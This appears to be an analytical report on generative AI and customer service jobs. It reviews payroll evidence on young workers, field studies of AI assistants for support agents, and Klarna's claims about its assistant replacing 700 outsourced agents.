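Employment of young workers in the two most exposed groups fell by 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while employment of young workers in the other three groups grew by 10%. The 19% figure means that employment in the exposed groups was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Nearly half of that gap comes from growth in the other groups. Some of the young people who would have become agents or programmers may be working in those other jobs.

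The gap appeared mostly because companies hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and base pay hardly responded. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where they use it mainly to help with their work.

One would also expect reduced hiring in contact centers, given their high attrition, and the people who don't get hired are disproportionately young.

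The evidence for customer service itself is less precise because the main results combine all exposed occupations, so the 19% could be too high or too low for agents. ADP Research named customer support and software development as occupations in which the first version had found a substantial decline among early-career workers. The news site Forkast reported from the July 2026 dashboard that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations was falling by about 3.8% a year, and that customer service representatives were particularly affected.

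The shortfall among young workers in the payroll study also can't explain most of the fall in the official count. Even if workers aged 22 to 25 held a fifth of all customer service jobs, which is probably an overestimate, a 19% shortfall among them would remove only about 4% of the occupation's jobs, and the official count fell by 10%. Older representatives must also have lost jobs or left without being replaced. Either customer service differs from other exposed occupations, where employment of experienced workers has held up, or something besides AI is reducing employment in it.

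### Objections and replies

One objection is that the cause was interest rates, which the Federal Reserve raised steeply in 2022 and 2023. Companies that had hired freely when borrowing was cheap cut back at about the time ChatGPT arrived. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap remains after they control for each occupation's exposure to higher rates, and when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations. The gap also kept widening until mid-2026, well after rates had peaked. This is a good reply for exposed occupations as a group, but it is weaker for customer service, because the household survey shows a large drop in 2024 and almost none in 2025.

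Another problem with the timing is that some of the divergence between exposed and less exposed occupations had begun before generative AI was in wide use, as the paper acknowledges. It argues that the pandemic had distorted hiring and that exposed young workers were back at roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, which would make the later decline a new development. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's summary, Tucker, a researcher at the US Census Bureau, found in 2026 that early-career hiring in exposed industries fell immediately after ChatGPT's release, but that some of these trends may have started earlier. An immediate fall is a little suspicious because companies needed months or years to connect a language model to their systems, so if AI were reducing the need for workers, the effect should have come with a delay. Managers could have stopped hiring in anticipation,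 but that would be an effect of forecasts about AI more than of AI itself.

Other objections are about the data. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, which suggests that part of it reflects a weak market for young graduates. That objection matters less for customer service agents, who usually need only a high school diploma, than for programmers. The gap is also larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys, but most of that difference is in education, health care and public administration, which are not the main employers of customer service representatives. A more general worry is that the estimates that account for each firm's overall hiring became more sensitive to how the calculation is set up after the researchers improved their data processing. The researchers describe their results as "early, descriptive indicators" and not as estimates of what AI caused.

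News coverage has been less careful. In *'It's not going away'*, Lichtenberg (2026) described Brynjolfsson to *Fortune*'s readers as the economist who "called the AI entry-level jobs crisis early" and has the evidence to support it.

Offshoring is the most important objection for contact centers, and the one the study does least to address. The summary of the 2026 revision describes checks for interest rates, remote work, technology firms and companies entering or leaving the sample, but none for work moving abroad. A job lost to an AI assistant looks the same in American payroll records as a job moved to Manila. The check for remote work may help a little, since jobs that can be done from home can often be sent overseas. But call center jobs are unusually easy to move abroad, and the savings are large. Rogelberg cites average pay of about $2,866 a month for American call center workers and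 a range of about $243 to $1,948 for Filipino ones.

Language models could also encourage offshoring. An agent-assist tool that suggests fluent English replies makes it easier to hire agents whose English is weaker, so a job could move abroad because of AI without software replacing the agent. In that case the two explanations would be compatible, though the exposure scores would still not have accounted for this mechanism.

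According to the Stanford lab, Johnston and Makridis found in 2026, using US data through 2024, that employment grew more in sectors with greater exposure to AI. This doesn't contradict the payroll study, because a bank can grow and hire more analysts and advisers while employing fewer contact center agents. But it means a sector's exposure is a poor guide to whether it will lose jobs.

Slok similarly argues that when contacts become cheaper, companies will want more of them, because they can serve more customers through more channels. The US figures don't support this so far, since the number of representatives should not have fallen by 10% if cheaper contacts were raising demand for agents everywhere. Contacts could be getting cheaper while work shifts to lower-wage countries, which would fit both the growth abroad and the decline in the US.

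### From a score to a number of jobs

Two occupations with high exposure scores, telemarketing and customer service, did go on to shrink. Telemarketing is weak evidence for the scores, since its trend over the previous twenty years would have led to the same prediction. Customer service is a better test because its employment had grown a lot over the two decades before 2022, so the scores were a more useful warning than the long-run trend.

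High scores were not a reliable sign of decline. GPT-4 rated every task of legal secretaries as E1 or E2, a ζ of 100%, yet their number rose slightly between May 2024 and May 2025, from 154,540 to 156,280. Correspondence clerks, for whom GPT-4 gave an α of 95%, fell from 6,260 to 4,290 over the same period. Two occupations over one year can't establish much, and the estimates for the clerks are rough because the group is so small. But the difference is consistent with E1 tasks, which a chatbot can do alone, disappearing sooner than E2 tasks, which require someone to build and connect new software. Eloundou and colleagues made that distinction in their scores, but quoting a single percentage tends to hide it.

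Estimating a change in jobs from an exposure score requires assumptions that the score doesn't provide. Suppose the Brookings figure is right, the 86% of tasks take up 86% of an agent's time, and AI halves the time they need. If every contact center adopted it and the number of contacts stayed the same, they would need 43% fewer agents. If a tenth of centers adopted it, the reduction would be about 4%. If contacts also grew by 5%, there would be no reduction. The 10% decline in the US count falls within that range, but so would almost any other result, and the scores could not have narrowed the range in 2023.

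## The first large field study of AI-assisted support agents

*Generative AI at Work*, first published by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in April 2023, measured how an AI assistant affected support agents' productivity, which exposure scores don't measure. Agents with the tool resolved 14% more customer problems per hour, and beginners gained the most. As far as the economists knew, nobody had studied generative AI at this scale in a workplace before. The final version, published in *The Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025, covered 5,172 agents and found an average gain of 15%.

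### The firm and the tool

The agents, most of them in the Philippines, worked for a Fortune 500 software company and helped American small businesses by chat. Half of the chats were about payroll and taxes or account access. The rest covered many rarer problems, such as withholding child support from an employee's wages. Managers estimated that bonuses for things like speed and resolved problems made up 20% to 40% of an agent's take-home pay, so agents had a reason to use anything that helped.

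The tool ran on GPT-3, a predecessor of the model behind ChatGPT. The tool's developer trained it further on the company's past chats, labeled with outcomes such as whether the agent had solved the problem and how long it took. This training gave more weight to chats by the best agents. The developer also trained the model to favor replies that showed empathy and pointed to the right technical documents.

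During a chat, the agent saw suggested replies and links to internal documentation. The model made no suggestions when it had too few examples of a topic. In normal operation, 30% to 40% of chats got no suggestions.

Most of the rollout took place in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter, about two years before ChatGPT came out. The result people discussed in 2023 therefore came from a much weaker model than the ones companies were then starting to buy.

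### How the economists isolated the effect

The company could not give everyone the tool at once because its contract capped the number of users and two employees of the developer taught all the training sessions in small groups. To avoid disrupting service, managers sent members of the same team to different sessions. In October 2020 about 5% of the average team had the tool, and by January 2021 about 70% did. For several months, agents with the tool worked alongside colleagues who did the same job without it.

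Brynjolfsson and colleagues used this overlap in a difference-in-differences analysis. It compares the change in an agent's output after getting the tool with the change over the same months among agents who didn't have it:

y_it = δ_t + α_i + βAI_it + γX_it + ε_it

Here y_it is the number of problems agent i resolved per hour in month t. The term δ_t captures whatever affected everyone that month, such as tax season, and α_i is the agent's usual level. X_it is the agent's time on the job, and ε_it is what remains unexplained. AI_it equals one once the agent has the tool, and β is the tool's effect.

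The estimated gain depends heavily on the controls, because managers tended to pick stronger agents for the tool. Agents who eventually got it resolved 2.0 problems an hour beforehand, compared with 1.7 for those who never did. Controlling only for month and location gives a gain of 24%. Also controlling for each agent's usual productivity and time on the job reduces the gain to 15%, or 0.30 problems an hour on a base of 1.97.

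The method assumes that both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. That assumption would fail if managers picked agents who were about to improve to receive the tool. As a check, the economists replaced each agent's own start date with the date the tool first reached that agent's team, so that a manager's choice among teammates no longer mattered. The estimated gain grew to 0.55 problems an hour.

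A small randomized pilot in August 2020, with about 50 agents, had similar effects. But the economists had no record of who was in the control group and had to compare the pilot's users with all the other agents, so it is weaker evidence than a randomized trial would normally be. Contractors also did not always record whether a chat had solved the problem, so the 15% comes from a subset of the agents, while the data on chat length and chats per hour cover all of them.

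### Who gained

Chats became 3.7 minutes (8.5%) shorter, and agents handled 15% more of them per hour. Shorter chats explain only part of that increase, because agents often had several chats open and could now handle more at once. The share of problems solved and customer satisfaction scores hardly changed, so agents were apparently not just closing chats early.

Gains varied widely between agents. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked agents on speed, problems solved and customer satisfaction before they got the tool. The lowest fifth resolved 36% more problems per hour with it. The top fifth showed no significant change in output, and their resolution rates and customer satisfaction fell slightly. Agents in their first month on the job also made large gains, while those with more than a year of experience made none. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported a gain of 34% for novice and low-skilled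 agents combined in a November 2023 revision and 30% in the final version.

New agents resolved about 1.8 problems an hour. With the tool, they reached 2.5 an hour in two months instead of eight to ten.

The economists ranked agents on a three-month average to reduce the risk that the weakest had just had a bad spell and would have recovered anyway. They also plotted raw output by skill group and found that it rose steadily in every group, whereas regression to the mean would have lowered the best agents' output.

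### Do the best agents' habits spread?

The economists think the model learned what the best agents do, including habits they could not have written down, and passed it on to everyone else. In their view, the best agents gained little because they were seeing their own methods. A simpler explanation is that the tool saves typing and searching, which helps slow agents most. The economists ran several tests that bear on which explanation is right.

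The economists first compared the wording of chats, on a scale where 1 means two texts have the same meaning. The similarity between strong and weak agents' chats was 0.55 without the tool and 0.61 with it, and the weaker agents' writing had changed more. An agent's own chats have a similarity of only 0.67 from one month to the next, so the tool closed about half the gap between 0.55 and that level. The economists call this evidence suggestive. Agents who paste in the same suggestions will sound alike even if they have learned nothing.

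Software failures gave a better test of whether agents had learned from the tool. It sometimes stopped working for minutes or hours, once because an engineer's load test crashed it. During these failures, agents' chats were still 15% to 25% shorter than before they had the tool, whereas agents who had only been copying suggestions should have slowed to their old speed. The improvement was small if the failure came a month after an agent started using the tool and larger after three months. Agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start showed this improvement, but those who often ignored them did not.

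These estimates are noisy because failures were rare. On normal days chats were only 10% to 15% shorter, and losing the tool should not make agents faster. The chats during failures were probably easier than usual, so the 15% to 25% estimate is likely too high.

Agents who followed the tool more closely also gained more. On average, agents used 38% of its suggestions. The fifth of agents who used the fewest in their first month gained 10%, while the fifth who used the most gained close to 25%. Agents weren't randomly assigned to use more or fewer suggestions, so those who benefited more may simply have chosen to use more.

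The results by topic are the hardest to explain by faster typing. Chats became about 10% shorter on the most common topics, 11% shorter on the rarest, and 14% shorter on moderately rare ones. This pattern would be expected if the tool supplies missing experience, because the model had seen enough of the moderately rare problems to help and the typical agent had not. Among equally common topics, the tool saved each agent the most time on the ones that agent had seen least.

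### English, politeness and turnover

About 80% of the agents were in the Philippines and wrote to American customers. The economists had Gemini, Google's language model, rate the agents' messages from 1 to 5, once for how easy they were to understand and once for how much they read like a native speaker's. The middle half of agents already scored between about 4.3 and 4.7. Both scores rose after agents got the tool, and they rose more in the Philippines than in the United States. Part of the improvement must be the tool's English, which agents were pasting in. That may not matter to an employer choosing where to hire, and the improvement supports the idea that such tools make offshoring easier.

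Customers also became more polite. On a scale from −1 to 1, the tone of their messages improved by 0.18, or half a standard deviation, while the agents' own tone barely changed. The share of chats in which customers asked to speak to a manager fell by almost a quarter, from about 6%.

Among agents in their first six months, attrition was about 10 percentage points lower with the tool, against a baseline of 25%. This estimate is less reliable than the productivity results. An agent leaves only once, so the economists could not compare agents with their own past, and managers may have given the tool to people they expected to stay. If the effect is real, it would slow job cuts at any firm that plans to shrink by not replacing agents who leave.

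### From 15% more output to fewer agents

In the staffing formula, if output per hour rises 15%, each contact takes 1/1.15, or 0.87, of the agent time it took before, so a center with constant volume would need 13% fewer agents. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate 12% fewer worker-hours, which is what the 14% gain in the first version of their paper implies.

This assumes that every agent has the tool, but only 1,636 of the 5,172 agents in the data ever used it. If a third of a center's agents had it, the center would need about 5% fewer agents. A center full of veterans would gain much less. Even if every agent had the tool, a 15% growth in contacts would mean the center needed as many agents as before. Gartner's forecast of 20% to 30% fewer agents would have required output per agent to rise by 25% to 43% at constant volume, well above the gain from this tool.

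The study did not address whether the firm employed fewer people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on wages or on how many agents the firm wanted to hire, and they wrote in 2023 that the paper was "not designed to shed light on the aggregate employment or wage effects". They thought demand for agents could rise if better service attracted customers who had avoided calling because of long waits, or fall if firms went on to build systems that replaced agents altogether. Brynjolfsson later examined employment directly in the payroll study.

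Several accounts of the study's first version went further than its data. Eastwood, in *Workers with less experience gain the most from generative AI*, wrote for MIT's business school that "the workers were upskilled, not replaced", but the data could not support the claim that workers were not replaced. In the same article, Danielle Li, one of the study's economists, asked whether a company whose agents resolve more chats would hire fewer of them.

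The headline of Stanford HAI's *Will Generative AI Make You More Productive at Work?* said yes for people who aren't already great at their jobs, which extends a finding about one company's support agents to work in general. Wong and Ma (2023) suggested in NPR's *How will generative AI such as ChatGPT affect the workplace?* that workers without much experience or an elite education might finally benefit from new technology. That benefit depends on pay, and the economists had no pay data. Managers thought bonuses might have risen, but the economists warned that firms often raise targets when too many agents meet them.

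The reassuring reading of the field study persisted into 2025, when *Cloning a Conversational Voice AI Agent from Call Recording Datasets for Telesales* cited the study's result as a sign that AI can empower human agents "rather than render them obsolete". That paper is about software that learns from a call center agent's recordings to make the calls itself.

### Later studies of tools for agents

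Other researchers have since measured the effects of such tools elsewhere. Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas of Harvard ran a year-long experiment with suggested replies in online chats, summarized in the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*. Agents got access on many different dates, and *Web Appendices for Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats* describes a check on whether agents' characteristics predicted those dates. Ni and colleagues ran their Alibaba trial over four weeks in early 2024 and included only agents who had been on the job for less than a year. In *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity*, Fouarge, Fregin and colleagues (2025) studied phone agents at a European financial company in 2023.

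| Study | Size | Design | Average effect | Newer or weaker agents | Longer-serving or stronger agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | 5,172 agents, 3 million chats | Staggered rollout | 15% more problems resolved per hour | 36% more | No significant change |
| Zhang and Narayandas | 138 agents, over 250,000 chats | Staggered rollout | Replies 22% faster | Response time 70% lower for a brand-new agent | Smaller gains |
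| Ni and colleagues | 5,940 agents, 2.56 million chats | Agents randomized | Chats 1.1% shorter | 5.7% shorter | No significant change |
| Fouarge and colleagues | About 150 agents, 188,000 calls | Staggered rollout by team | Calls 9% to 10% shorter | 17% shorter | 7% shorter |

Every agent in the Alibaba trial was fairly new, yet the average chat became only about five seconds shorter. One reason is that agents used the suggestions in only 21.5% of chats. Using them in every chat would still have shortened chats by only about 4%. The tool mainly helped agents identify the problem, which took 36 seconds of a nearly eight-minute chat. In the average chat, customers also took longer to reply than agents did, and the tool did not significantly speed up customers' replies.

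The tool had a larger effect on ratings. Among the fifth of agents with the lowest ratings before the trial, access to it raised ratings by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. That is a large improvement in service, but it barely changes the number of agents Alibaba needs.

Ni and colleagues also looked into why the best agents did worse. When these agents used the tool, they spent about 27% more time away in other chats, and more of their customers came back within ten minutes. A likely reason is that the tool made it easier to start on another customer while the first one waited.

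At the financial company, software that did not use generative AI labeled every call by topic, communication style and time on hold. Trainers used the results in their regular sessions with agents. Before that, they had picked three calls per agent to discuss. Newer agents improved mostly by putting customers on hold for less time. Because the agents never saw the software, the gains must have come from learning, which makes the evidence from the software failures in *Generative AI at Work* more believable.

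Fouarge and colleagues found no increase in the average number of calls agents handled per day, because customers decide when to call. Agents spent the time they saved waiting for calls. Faster work reduces staffing only if managers then schedule fewer agents.

Zhang and Narayandas found that faster, kinder replies barely improved the mood of customers complaining repeatedly about the same thing, such as a recurring delivery problem, because the agent could not fix the cause. They also found that customers who had just failed to get help from a chatbot suspected that a very quick reply came from another bot. In *Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents*, a paper about a meal delivery company, they report that the tool improved the mood of agents who only answered chats, but agents who also worked in other channels felt worse.

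Beginners do not always gain the most. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the research, describes an experiment that randomly assigned 3,144 customers to 40 sales agents, who worked with or without help from a chatbot. The less skilled agents slowed down and reported stress, while the more skilled ones kept their speed or improved it and enjoyed the work more. However, 40 agents is a small sample, and *Verified, not generated* (2026) reports that in another study, inexperienced e-commerce sales agents gained nearly six times as much as experienced ones.

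*Verified, not generated* also offers an explanation for such conflicts. Weaker workers catch up when the AI supplies expertise they lack or is reliably right, but fall behind when they have to judge which advice to take. Technical support fits the first case because some colleague has already found a solution to most problems.

### AI assistants compared with human agents

Fewer trials have compared an AI assistant directly with human agents, and the early results favored the humans.

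Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, studied phone calls to borrowers who had missed a payment to a Chinese consumer lender. Each month the lender randomly selected a tenth of its newly overdue debts above 300 yuan (about $42). For the first five days, AI called half the borrowers and people called the other half. After that, people called everyone. By the fifth day, the AI group had repaid 12 percentage points less of the overdue amount. Human callers then closed most of the gap within days, but 0.8 points remained after a month and barely shrank over the rest of the year.

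Debt collection is harder than most customer service because the caller has to persuade someone to part with money. The software was also old, and its biggest improvement came in 2021. After that improvement, the AI collected 3 points more in the first five days, but the people who took over on the sixth day collected 3 points less because the remaining debts were harder to collect. Contact centers face the same problem when software takes the easy calls and leaves people the harder ones.

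Wang and colleagues tested an AI assistant at Alibaba in August 2024. It could attempt only 5.8% of chats and finished 35% of those without a human, or about 2% of all chats. The chats it finished were 65% shorter than similar chats with a human, and customers did not come back with the same problem more often. Customers rated these chats 0.86 points lower out of five, probably because they disliked the AI's way of communicating.

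Chats that a human had to take over from the AI took longer than if a human had handled them from the start, by 19% when the AI couldn't solve the problem and by 41% when the software flagged a frustrated customer. But the average duration across all chats fell by 3.2%, partly because the chats the AI never touched became slightly shorter. Those chats also got better ratings, because workers could pay more attention to them.

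Alibaba gave the system to all its workers the day after the trial ended, despite the lower ratings. A company may reasonably accept somewhat worse results from software that costs much less. *Selling in the Wild* (2026) compares an AI sales assistant with 59 human chat workers on 20 websites. It allows for this tradeoff by counting the AI as good enough if the researchers can be confident that its sales rate is less than a tenth below the humans'.

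A more recent test had a much larger effect on agents' time. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) describes software that first suggested actions to agents in a live support operation and learned from how they responded, then did some of the work itself and left the rest to people. Agents' working time per customer fell 39%, from 227 seconds to 139, and graders who did not know who had handled a case found no significant difference in correctness.

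If contact volume stayed the same, that operation would need 39% fewer agents, which is more than the top of Gartner's range. But this is only one operation, and it counts a case as automated even if the customer simply stops replying. A later message from the same person starts a new case. Some of the reduction could therefore come from customers who gave up.

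## Klarna: an AI assistant said to do the work of 700 agents

In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish buy-now-pay-later company, announced that its new AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. This became one of the most widely quoted numbers about AI and contact center jobs. A little over a year later its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had focused too much on cost and was recruiting people again. Commentators have since cited Klarna as evidence both for and against the claim that AI replaces agents.

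### The hiring freeze

Klarna stopped hiring anyone except engineers in October 2023. That December, according to The Next Web's *Klarna freezes hiring, citing AI ‘productivity gains’* (2023), Siemiatkowski told the British newspaper the *Telegraph* that tools like ChatGPT meant the company needed "fewer people to do the same thing". He planned to shrink Klarna by not replacing people who left, rather than through layoffs.

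The company had already been shrinking for other reasons. It laid off about 800 people in 2022, when investors became less willing to fund its losses. Banking Dive, citing Klarna's share prospectus, reports that it had 5,527 full-time employees at the end of 2022, 4,352 a year later and 3,422 at the end of 2024. Headcount fell 21% in each year, but the hiring freeze covered only the last three months of 2023. Munis (2026), in *Klarna’s CEO agrees with Dario Amodei*, puts Klarna's attrition at about 20% a year, so either the company was replacing very few people even before the freeze or unusually many left in 2023. A Klarna spokesperson said AI did not directly explain the 2023 decline (Hogg 2024, *Klarna froze hiring because of AI*).

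### The February 2024 announcement

On February 27, 2024, Klarna (2024) announced that an assistant built on OpenAI's technology had been live worldwide for a month. It had handled 2.3 million conversations, two thirds of Klarna's customer service chats, in more than 35 languages, covering refunds, returns, cancellations, disputes and wrong invoices. Klarna said that customers were as satisfied with it as with human agents, that they resolved their issues in under 2 minutes instead of 11, and that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%. The company expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit in 2024. Shares in outsourcers fell after the news.

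Siemiatkowski explained two of these figures in CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers*. Klarna outsources all its customer service. It had been using about 3,000 agents on average and now needed "a little more than 2,000". The $40 million was the difference between Klarna's budget for outsourcers that year and what it now expected to pay them.

Seven hundred agents is 23% of 3,000. By that measure, Klarna was within Gartner's predicted range of 20% to 30% fewer agents about two years before the deadline. The 23% is also far above the average cut of about 3.5% that Gartner's 2026 survey implies.

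### Checking the figure of 700

A full-time agent works about 150 hours a month, so 700 agents work about 6.3 million minutes. That is 2.7 minutes for each of the assistant's 2.3 million chats, compared with the 11 minutes a chat used to take. If every chat had taken an agent 11 minutes, the assistant would have done the work of about 2,800 people, nearly all the agents Klarna was paying for.

Part of the difference is that the 11 minutes are the customer's time, and an agent can answer someone else while a customer looks for an order number. If each agent kept four chats open at once, the 2,800 would become almost exactly 700. Klarna may have assumed something like that, but it did not explain the calculation in its press release. Four is a lot, though. The figures in the field study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues imply that its agents had an average of at least 1.3 chats open at a time.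 Agents also can't spend all 150 hours on chats. At 100 hours, which is probably more realistic, 700 agents would each have needed six chats open at once.

The assistant's chats were probably also much easier than average. Siemiatkowski later gave "Hey, did I pay Klarna?" as a typical question. Assuming agents handled two chats at once and worked 150 hours a month, the figure of 700 would be right if those chats used to take about five and a half minutes each, half the old average, which seems believable.

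The number of agents who stayed supports the same conclusion. If 2.3 million chats were two thirds of the total, people still answered about 1.15 million a month. Subtracting 700 from 3,000 leaves 2,300 agents, who would have had 18 minutes for each chat, compared with 2.7 minutes for each chat the assistant took. The true gap must be smaller, because some agents probably answered phone calls or emails instead, but it would have to be very wide for two thirds of the chats to be only 23% of the work.

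Some of the 2.3 million conversations may not have saved an agent any time. Klarna counted the conversations the assistant "has had", which could include those it transferred to a person. Gergely Orosz, a technology writer, tested the assistant and found that it accurately recited Klarna's help documents, then quickly passed him to a human. He called it "a filter to get to customer support" (Ivanova, 2025, *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*). If a third of the conversations were transferred, the assistant finished about 1.5 million, and 700 agents handling those would have had 4.1 minutes for each.

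Other conversations might never have reached an agent at a company with better self-service. Siemiatkowski admitted in May 2025 that Klarna had not been "the best company in the world" at phone menus and FAQ pages. March (2025), in *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*, argues that other companies have struggled to match Klarna's results because its self-service had been weak. A bank whose customers already check their balances in an app, for example, would have fewer easy questions left for an AI assistant.

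The figure of 700 agents is plausible, and if anything low, for 2.3 million chats. The "two thirds" figure is easier to misread, because the assistant's share of chats was almost three times the share of agents whose work it was said to do.

### The effect on costs

The $40 million is harder to check because Klarna compared its spending with a budget it did not publish. Dividing the $40 million by 700 gives about $57,000 per agent. That would be a normal price for an outsourced agent in a rich country, including supervisors, offices and the outsourcer's profit, but a high one for an agent in the Philippines.

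Klarna spent $287 million on customer service and operations in 2022, $240 million in 2023 and $203 million in 2024, according to figures that Fintech Takes, a newsletter about financial technology, took from Klarna's prospectus. Spending fell by $37 million in 2024, close to what Klarna had promised, but it had already fallen by $47 million in 2023, before the assistant launched. The newsletter concluded that generative AI may have done less for Klarna than the company suggested.

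This is a fair objection, with some qualifications. The two falls were almost the same in percentage terms, 16% and 15%, and cutting at the same rate tends to get harder over time. Klarna's agents also had an agent-assist tool before the AI assistant arrived, so AI may have contributed to the earlier savings, although Siemiatkowski did not say when they got it. The value of purchases through Klarna also rose 27% between 2022 and 2024, so the cost of customer service per dollar of purchases fell by about 44%. The accounts are consistent both with an assistant that saved tens of millions of dollars and with a cost-cutting program that would have continued without it.

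### Employees, outsourced agents and agents never hired

In August 2024 Siemiatkowski told the *Financial Times* that he wanted to reduce Klarna to about 2,000 employees. *Klarna has 1,800 employees it hopes AI will render obsolete* (Hogg, 2024) put the headcount at 3,800, down from a peak of 5,000. The target had no deadline, and Klarna would again rely on attrition and leave most vacancies unfilled.

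News reports often mentioned this plan and the 700 agents together, which made it easy to think, wrongly, that Klarna had dismissed hundreds of its own agents because of a chatbot. CX Dive, a trade news site, wrote in May 2025 that Klarna had "laid off workers" when it went all in on AI. The layoffs were in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and Siemiatkowski says none of the 800 people laid off were customer service agents. The 700 also can't be part of the fall in Klarna's headcount, which never included agents.

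In early 2026 CX Dive reported that Klarna had shrunk from 7,000 employees to 3,000 by using AI. The prospectus shows that the company was already down to 5,527 at the end of 2022, when ChatGPT was one month old, so more than a third of that decline had nothing to do with ChatGPT.

The assistant took over work done by outsourced agents. Siemiatkowski said in the podcast interview CX Dive was reporting on that none of them lost a job, because their employers moved them to other clients. He did not employ them and may not know what happened to each one, but his claim could be largely true. An outsourcer with 3,000 agents and 40% annual attrition loses about 100 a month, so it could absorb the loss of 700 positions in seven months by not replacing people who leave. There would still be 700 fewer jobs for new recruits, who would have no way of knowing that Klarna's assistant was the reason they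 weren't hired.

The $40 million also includes the cost of any extra agents that Klarna had budgeted for as it grew. Layoff counts don't include these agents, but with purchases growing as fast as Klarna's, not hiring them could become the largest part of the assistant's effect.

### The May 2025 interview

In an interview Bloomberg published on May 8, 2025, Siemiatkowski said that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" in how Klarna organized customer service, and that the result was "lower quality". He promised that customers would always be able to reach a human and said that Klarna was recruiting.

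Ivanova reports that the pilot had only two freelance agents, who could choose their own hours and work from anywhere in Sweden. Siemiatkowski called it an "Uber type of setup". Pay started at 400 kronor (about $41), presumably per hour, which would be nearly twice the median wage of an American customer service representative. Klarna wanted to recruit students, professionals and some of its keenest customers.

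He also told Bloomberg that one goal was to replace the thousands of outsourced agents Klarna was still using. If the pilot grew, it would replace some people with others whom Klarna expected to be better at the job, though headlines described the company as replacing AI with people. He later complained that outsourced agents had "limited product knowledge and followed rigid templates", as March reports.

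That same week, a spokesperson told Ivanova that Klarna was still not replacing employees who left, apart from the freelance agents, and that "we're very much still AI-first". Another spokesperson told CX Dive that the assistant still handled two thirds of all inquiries. Later that month, Siemiatkowski said it was doing the work of 800 agents, up from 700. In June, he addressed the headlines at a conference in London, saying that "two things can be true at the same time" (Davis, 2025, *Klarna CEO says company will use humans to offer VIP customer service*).

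| | Early 2024 | After May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of inquiries the assistant handled | Two thirds of chats | Two thirds, according to Klarna |
| Work in full-time equivalents | 700 | 800 in May, 853 by November |
| Access to a human agent | On request | On request, with more publicity |
| Who the human agents were | Outsourced | Outsourced, plus freelancers recruited by Klarna |
| Replacing employees who left | No, except engineers | No, except freelance agents |
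| What Klarna emphasized | Speed and savings | Human service as a premium |

"Reversal" is too strong a word for this. Klarna changed how it talked about human service and whom it wanted to provide it, and the second change had barely started. Klarna had already promised access to a human in its February 2024 press release, which said that customers could still choose a live agent.

The two-thirds share is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because Klarna seems to have been repeating its figures from the first month. The spokesperson gave it together with an 82% improvement in response times and a 25% drop in repeat issues. The original announcement included the same 25% drop, and the fall it reported from 11 minutes to 2 is an improvement of 82%. The share could therefore have moved in either direction by 2025. The growth from 700 to 800 full-time equivalents is better evidence that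 Klarna had not scaled the assistant back.

### Klarna and its critics on quality

Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, called Klarna "almost the poster child for bad AI deployment" in a November 2025 article in CX Dive. She said the company had gone too far in cutting costs, that customers complained of generic answers, and that it had laid off representatives who knew the business. Julie Geller of Info-Tech Research Group, another research firm, had similarly concluded in May that AI should support human agents, not replace them.

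Leggett's point about layoffs is wrong if it refers to Klarna's own employees, though the company may well have lost knowledge that outsourced agents had built up. Klarna reported early in 2025 that consumer satisfaction had not dropped after the rollout, and in November it again said the assistant's quality was on a par with that of human agents.

Both accounts could be accurate, because the assistant and the agents do not get the same questions. A customer asking whether a payment went through is easier to satisfy than one in a dispute with a shop, and Siemiatkowski himself says that satisfaction with complex problems tends to be higher with a skilled agent. The assistant could therefore match the agents' average score and still do worse than a person would on the same chat. Wang and colleagues found such a gap at Alibaba when they compared similar chats, and an overall average like Klarna's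 can't rule one out.

It also can't show that quality fell. The best evidence for that is Siemiatkowski's admission, which he made, like most of his earlier claims about AI, while preparing to sell shares to the public. Leggett wondered how much of the savings story was meant to look good before the sale, which took place in September 2025. The costs and headcounts in Klarna's filings are more reliable than its full-time-equivalent figures, which it has published no method for calculating.

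### The figures for late 2025 and 2026

In November 2025 Siemiatkowski said the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time agents and had saved $60 million. In early 2026 Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support* put the assistant's work at the equivalent of more than 850 agents.

That is 22% more than the original 700, but Klarna's active customers rose 28% during 2025, from 92 million to 118 million. If contacts grew at the same rate, an assistant that handled an unchanged share of them would have gone from 700 to almost 900 full-time equivalents. The new figure does not show that the assistant was handling harder work. The $60 million could be a yearly saving, which would be $70,000 per agent, or the total since launch, which would be about $34 million a year, less than Klarna had forecast for 2024 alone.

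Klarna's spending on customer service started to rise again in 2025. CX Dive reported that customer service and operations cost $50 million in the third quarter, up from $42 million a year before. Klarna listed $53 million and $44 million in its results, probably because it included some costs that CX Dive's figures leave out. The increase was about 20% in both sets of figures, while purchases grew by 25%. In the fourth quarter, the cost rose 10% to $51 million and purchases grew by 32%, according to Klarna's *Form 6-K* (2026), a filing with the US stock market regulator.

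So customer service costs were still falling relative to the business, by about 4% to 5% in the third quarter and 17% in the fourth. Higher spending on human agents could explain part of the third-quarter increase, but Klarna's accounts do not separate agents from software or other operations. Currency movements also raised the figures in dollars, and without them the fourth-quarter increase was 2%.

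Headcount also kept falling, to about 2,800 employees at the end of 2025, 49% fewer than three years earlier. Siemiatkowski now expects fewer than 2,000 by 2030 and still plans no layoffs. Fortune (2024) reported that he had won employees over by promising them a share of the savings. By February 2026, pay per employee had risen by nearly 50%, according to Munis.

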